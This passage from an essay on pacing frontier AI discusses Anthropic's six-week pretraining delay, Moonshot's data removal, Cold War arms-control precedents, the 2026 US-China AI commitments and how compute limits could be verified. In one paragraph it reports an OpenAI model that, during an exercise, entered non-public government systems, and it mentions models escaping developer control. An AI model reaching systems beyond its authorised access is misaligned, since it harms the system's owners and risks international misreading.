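Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A pause after an accident can't prevent that accident, and a company facing loss of control might not get a second chance.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

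A delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is harder to explain as an accident. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January so that it could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He argued that AI companies need to slow down, though he still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

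Constantin lists further measures at Anthropic. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters that block misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. More than 100 employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people who had worked on making models more capable. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones.

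Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Six weeks would be 12% to 23% of that lead. This is the closest a company has come to using part of a lead for safety, as supporters of racing say a leader could.

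Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project that suggests a median postponement of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed the run but not its research. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods and use whatever they find when the run begins.

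The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply again to every new frontier model. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how much each version would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
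| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they depend on the developer following the rule for as long as AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

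Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could help settle this if they are allowed to see how the company uses its chips. They would need to compare that use with the schedule Anthropic had before it decided on the delay, and the company has not made that schedule public.

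Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or they may have expected caution to be good for business, but we can't tell which from one morning's share price.

Amodei has long argued that caution can be good for business, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. There is some independent support for this in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which notes that two of OpenAI's internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy. Competition for customers can lower standards, but companies also compete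 for staff and reputation, which can raise them.

If rivals copied Anthropic's 2023 promise, they may also copy its withdrawal of that promise in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to influence rivals, which encourages them to go faster as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody can observe how quickly or carefully the field would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

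The delay counts against the models' simplest prediction. Anthropic slowed down even though it had close rivals, no law required it to, and no one had promised to follow. The day before the announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini model. But Anthropic kept the delay short enough to remain in the race, as a company would if it valued safety but still feared falling behind.

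### What Moonshot removed

The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a less capable model rather than a delay. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

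Few developers quantify what they lose by taking a precaution. Moonshot was competing with American and other Chinese companies, and a model that is worse at breaking into software may also be worse at finding flaws that the software's owner wants to fix. The case doesn't fit Amodei's view that Chinese projects are the careless ones, though it concerns misuse, not alignment.

Moonshot had a particular reason to remove the material from the training data, because it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, on 4 November. Anyone can run a published model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or block requests. Removing the material is therefore a more durable safeguard than a filter, though a skilled user could still train the model further on what was removed.

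Moonshot may also have lost little business through the sacrifice. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with published weights on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Even after the removal, it was also far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored only 33% on the hacking test. Only a case where a precaution threatened Moonshot's lead would show how far competition limits its caution.

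## Agreements between rivals to limit the danger

A company that delayed longer than Anthropic did would take a greater risk if it didn't know whether its rivals would wait too. An agreement can give each side a reason to expect the other to hold back.

To stop a race, an agreement must define what it limits, so that both sides can tell a violation from ordinary activity. It must let each side detect cheating early enough to respond. It must also leave neither side worse off for complying, even when one has done its part and the other hasn't yet.

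How early inspectors must detect cheating depends on how fast a cheater could finish. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret project. If the project takes a year, they have a 93% chance of catching it before it finishes. If it takes two months, the chance is 36%.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and advisers proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. Oppenheimer was the main author of their scientific argument. The group doubted that inspectors could police plants run by individual countries, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Under the proposal, any country enriching uranium on its own would be in violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions.

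Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls separately.

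Either order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its roughly nine bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was doing so, and started its first reactor on 25 December 1946. At the end of that month the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

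The Baruch Plan defined its limits unusually well. It failed because the Soviet government would not accept intrusive inspections or give up its veto, and because neither country would take the first risky step. A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan, since Stalin might have refused to give up his bomb project anyway.

### Limits that outsiders could check

Later negotiators had more success limiting things that each country could observe from outside the other's borders. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both under pressure to stop nuclear tests, which were spreading radioactive fallout. But instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections of suspicious sites a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

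In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It left out underground tests but banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions without sending inspectors. American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty was easy to keep because neither country had to give up developing new warheads.

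In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, for five years. The other limited defences against missiles, because these defences had given each side a reason to build more missiles to get through them. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other needed to check.

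SALT I did not limit warheads, partly because a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The United States was already deploying a missile that carried three. By replacing 100 single-warhead missiles with these, it could gain 200 warheads and stay within the freeze. A limit on what satellites can count may therefore push competitors to make gains that satellites miss. A limit on AI chips could similarly encourage developers to get more out of each chip.

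### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether an agent is banned therefore depends on what it is for. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so even an inspector on site might not be sure which it was making, and the convention provides for no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

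The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organization of nominally civilian institutes that worked on weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected in 1989.

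Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections Soviet scientists could not see that the United States was complying. The lack of inspections also kept the Americans from proving that the Soviet Union was cheating.

### The hotline

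During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. The agreement didn't limit weapons, so there was nothing to cheat on, and neither country lost anything by having the link.

President Johnson used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. He told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention.

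In 1971 the two countries made a further agreement that obliged them to report dangerous incidents, which the hotline had not done. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May meeting produced the least on AI. During it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He said they would also set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.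 Bessent thought China was interested because the United States was ahead.

The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but not AI. But a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that the two sides had signed nothing.

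At the September summit, the United States and China committed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which announce both commitments in nearly identical language. But the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI, even though the White House had announced that both leaders agreed on the new name. The name could matter if negotiators want to limit superintelligence in the stricter sense, because the American term now covers every chatbot.

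The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. Xi told Trump that the right approach was to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Besides the AI channel, the two countries agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). That work might do as much to prevent an accidental war as anything they agreed on AI.

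On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips again. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. They don't contradict anything Trump had promised, but Chinese officials see the United States talking about shared safety while taking measures that slow only China. That makes it harder to persuade them that an agreement would leave them no worse off.

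After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told foreign leaders that he opposed robust global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

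The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had set a precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account of Shenzhen is vaguer. According to the Xinhua report in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report does not mention minimum guardrails or military decisions. Xi's call for human control is broad enough to include what Bessent described, but China has not publicly committed to the American version.

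### Whether the dialogue has met

China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during recent trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their whole meeting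 lasted only an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview afterwards describes a separate session of experts. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

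### How the 2026 commitments measure up

None of these commitments would slow the development of AI, and most don't yet define anything that a country could violate.

| Commitment | What it limits | Could the other side detect cheating? | Cost of complying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse (May) | Nothing published | No | Probably small, since both fear criminals |
| Dialogue (September) | Nothing | Not needed, since an absence is obvious | Small, unless experts reveal useful methods |
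| Incident channel (September) | Nothing; it calls for warnings | Only if the incident comes out some other way | A warning may reveal a weakness |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Not defined | No | Unknown |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Military action by AI alone | Hardly ever | Small for major operations, larger where speed matters |

The incident channel is the most promising, because a hotline can be useful without limiting anything. But unlike the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, it still doesn't describe what to report and what to do next. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify, and in mid-November EconoTimes still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should follow a warning. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared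 criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

An accident from June 2026 shows why the criteria matter. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, Chinese officials might have suspected American spies. A quick warning could have calmed them. But the channel would connect the two governments, and most of the accidents happen inside companies, so OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government, which would then have had to consider it serious enough to pass on.

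A country might also prefer not to report that a model has escaped its developer's control, because a rival would learn what the model can do and how poorly the developer guards it. Kyle Chan suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with sharing technical information that isn't sensitive. That could build some trust, though it would probably leave out the most dangerous incidents.

The promise about military decisions is the only one of the five that rules something out, but Bessent gave two versions of it in the same interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any" military decision, and in the other, only in "major" operations. Leaders have their own reasons not to let software start a war, so they would probably keep the narrower promise without any inspection. The broader version would cover defences against missiles and cyberattacks, where a human may be too slow and a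 country that keeps its promise could lose. Outsiders cannot see whether an officer studied the computer's advice or approved it in two seconds.

### What outsiders could check in AI

An agreement to slow AI itself would have to limit something that can be counted, and chips are the best candidate. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, developers need them in large numbers, and each one has a serial number. Governments could require manufacturers to report every sale and owners to report where their chips are. But smugglers have already got around American export controls, and Chinese buyers who own forbidden chips would not want to declare them. Huawei's production records are in China, so American officials would also need access to its factories.

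Satellites can find the largest data centres but measure them less accurately. Epoch AI's upper estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger was nearly four times its lower estimate. Such estimates are precise enough to notice another site as large as Colossus 2, but not to enforce a strict limit.

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more, including whether it is training a large model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this without watching every calculation. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later give a record of its training runs to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. If a chip had been working on something else, its fingerprints would match none of the declared runs.

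Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 100 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 1,000 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 chips, it rises to 95%. But no two rival states have tried this, and it works only for chips that inspectors know about. Both governments would also have to trust the devices that save the fingerprints.

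Large training runs take weeks or months, so inspectors could catch a forbidden one before it finished. Other violations would be too fast or too small for them to catch. A spy can copy a finished model in hours, and a few researchers with modest equipment can discover a better training method and share it by email. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether people were using an existing model for ordinary programming or for designing its successor.

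It would be even harder to verify that a system is safe. Inspectors can count the chips that trained a model, but they can't learn from the count what the model can do or whether it will follow instructions once nobody is testing it. A promise to limit computing power could therefore be checked much like the SALT limits on launchers, but a promise to do only safe research would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because it would depend on purposes that outsiders can't see.

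### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed proposal for a halt led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to put it under international monitoring.

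The two limits fit together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of these calculations per second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so groups of chips too small to monitor would also be too slow to matter. Huawei's site at Horinger could do it in under nine hours, so occasional visits to large sites would not be enough to enforce the limit. But a run a thousand times larger, and far more likely to produce something dangerous, would take the same site almost a year, which should give permanent monitors enough time to notice it.

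The two countries would have to stop at the same time, which avoids the Baruch Plan's problem of who goes first. They could still disagree about whether the halt was fair. American officials could object that the United States was giving up the benefit of a large lead in chips, while Chinese officials could object that the agreement would keep China in second place while it lasted.

The strongest objection is that better methods would gradually defeat a limit on computing power. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing power today, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is slightly more than outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. The limit would have to keep falling until it covered groups of chips too small for anyone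 to track.

The draft tries to prevent this by also banning research that would bring superintelligence closer. Besides monitoring chips, it relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, since it employed tens of thousands of people, yet the first senior defector came more than 15 years after it expanded. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people, and AI models, which already do a growing share of AI research, could replace many of them.

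Monitoring chips would partly answer the objection by slowing research as well as training, because researchers usually need many chips to find out whether a promising method works in a large model. The draft also accepts that advances in AI could weaken the agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Trump's opposition to global rules makes adoption unlikely in the near future.

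A shorter halt would be easier to enforce than an indefinite one, because new methods would have less time to weaken it. At the same rate of progress, a training run at the legal limit would be 27 times as effective after three years, but only 1.7 times as effective after six months. The two governments could agree to a six-month halt and renew it only if the inspections had worked. Six months might not be long enough to solve alignment, but it would give each country its first direct evidence of whether the other keeps such a promise.
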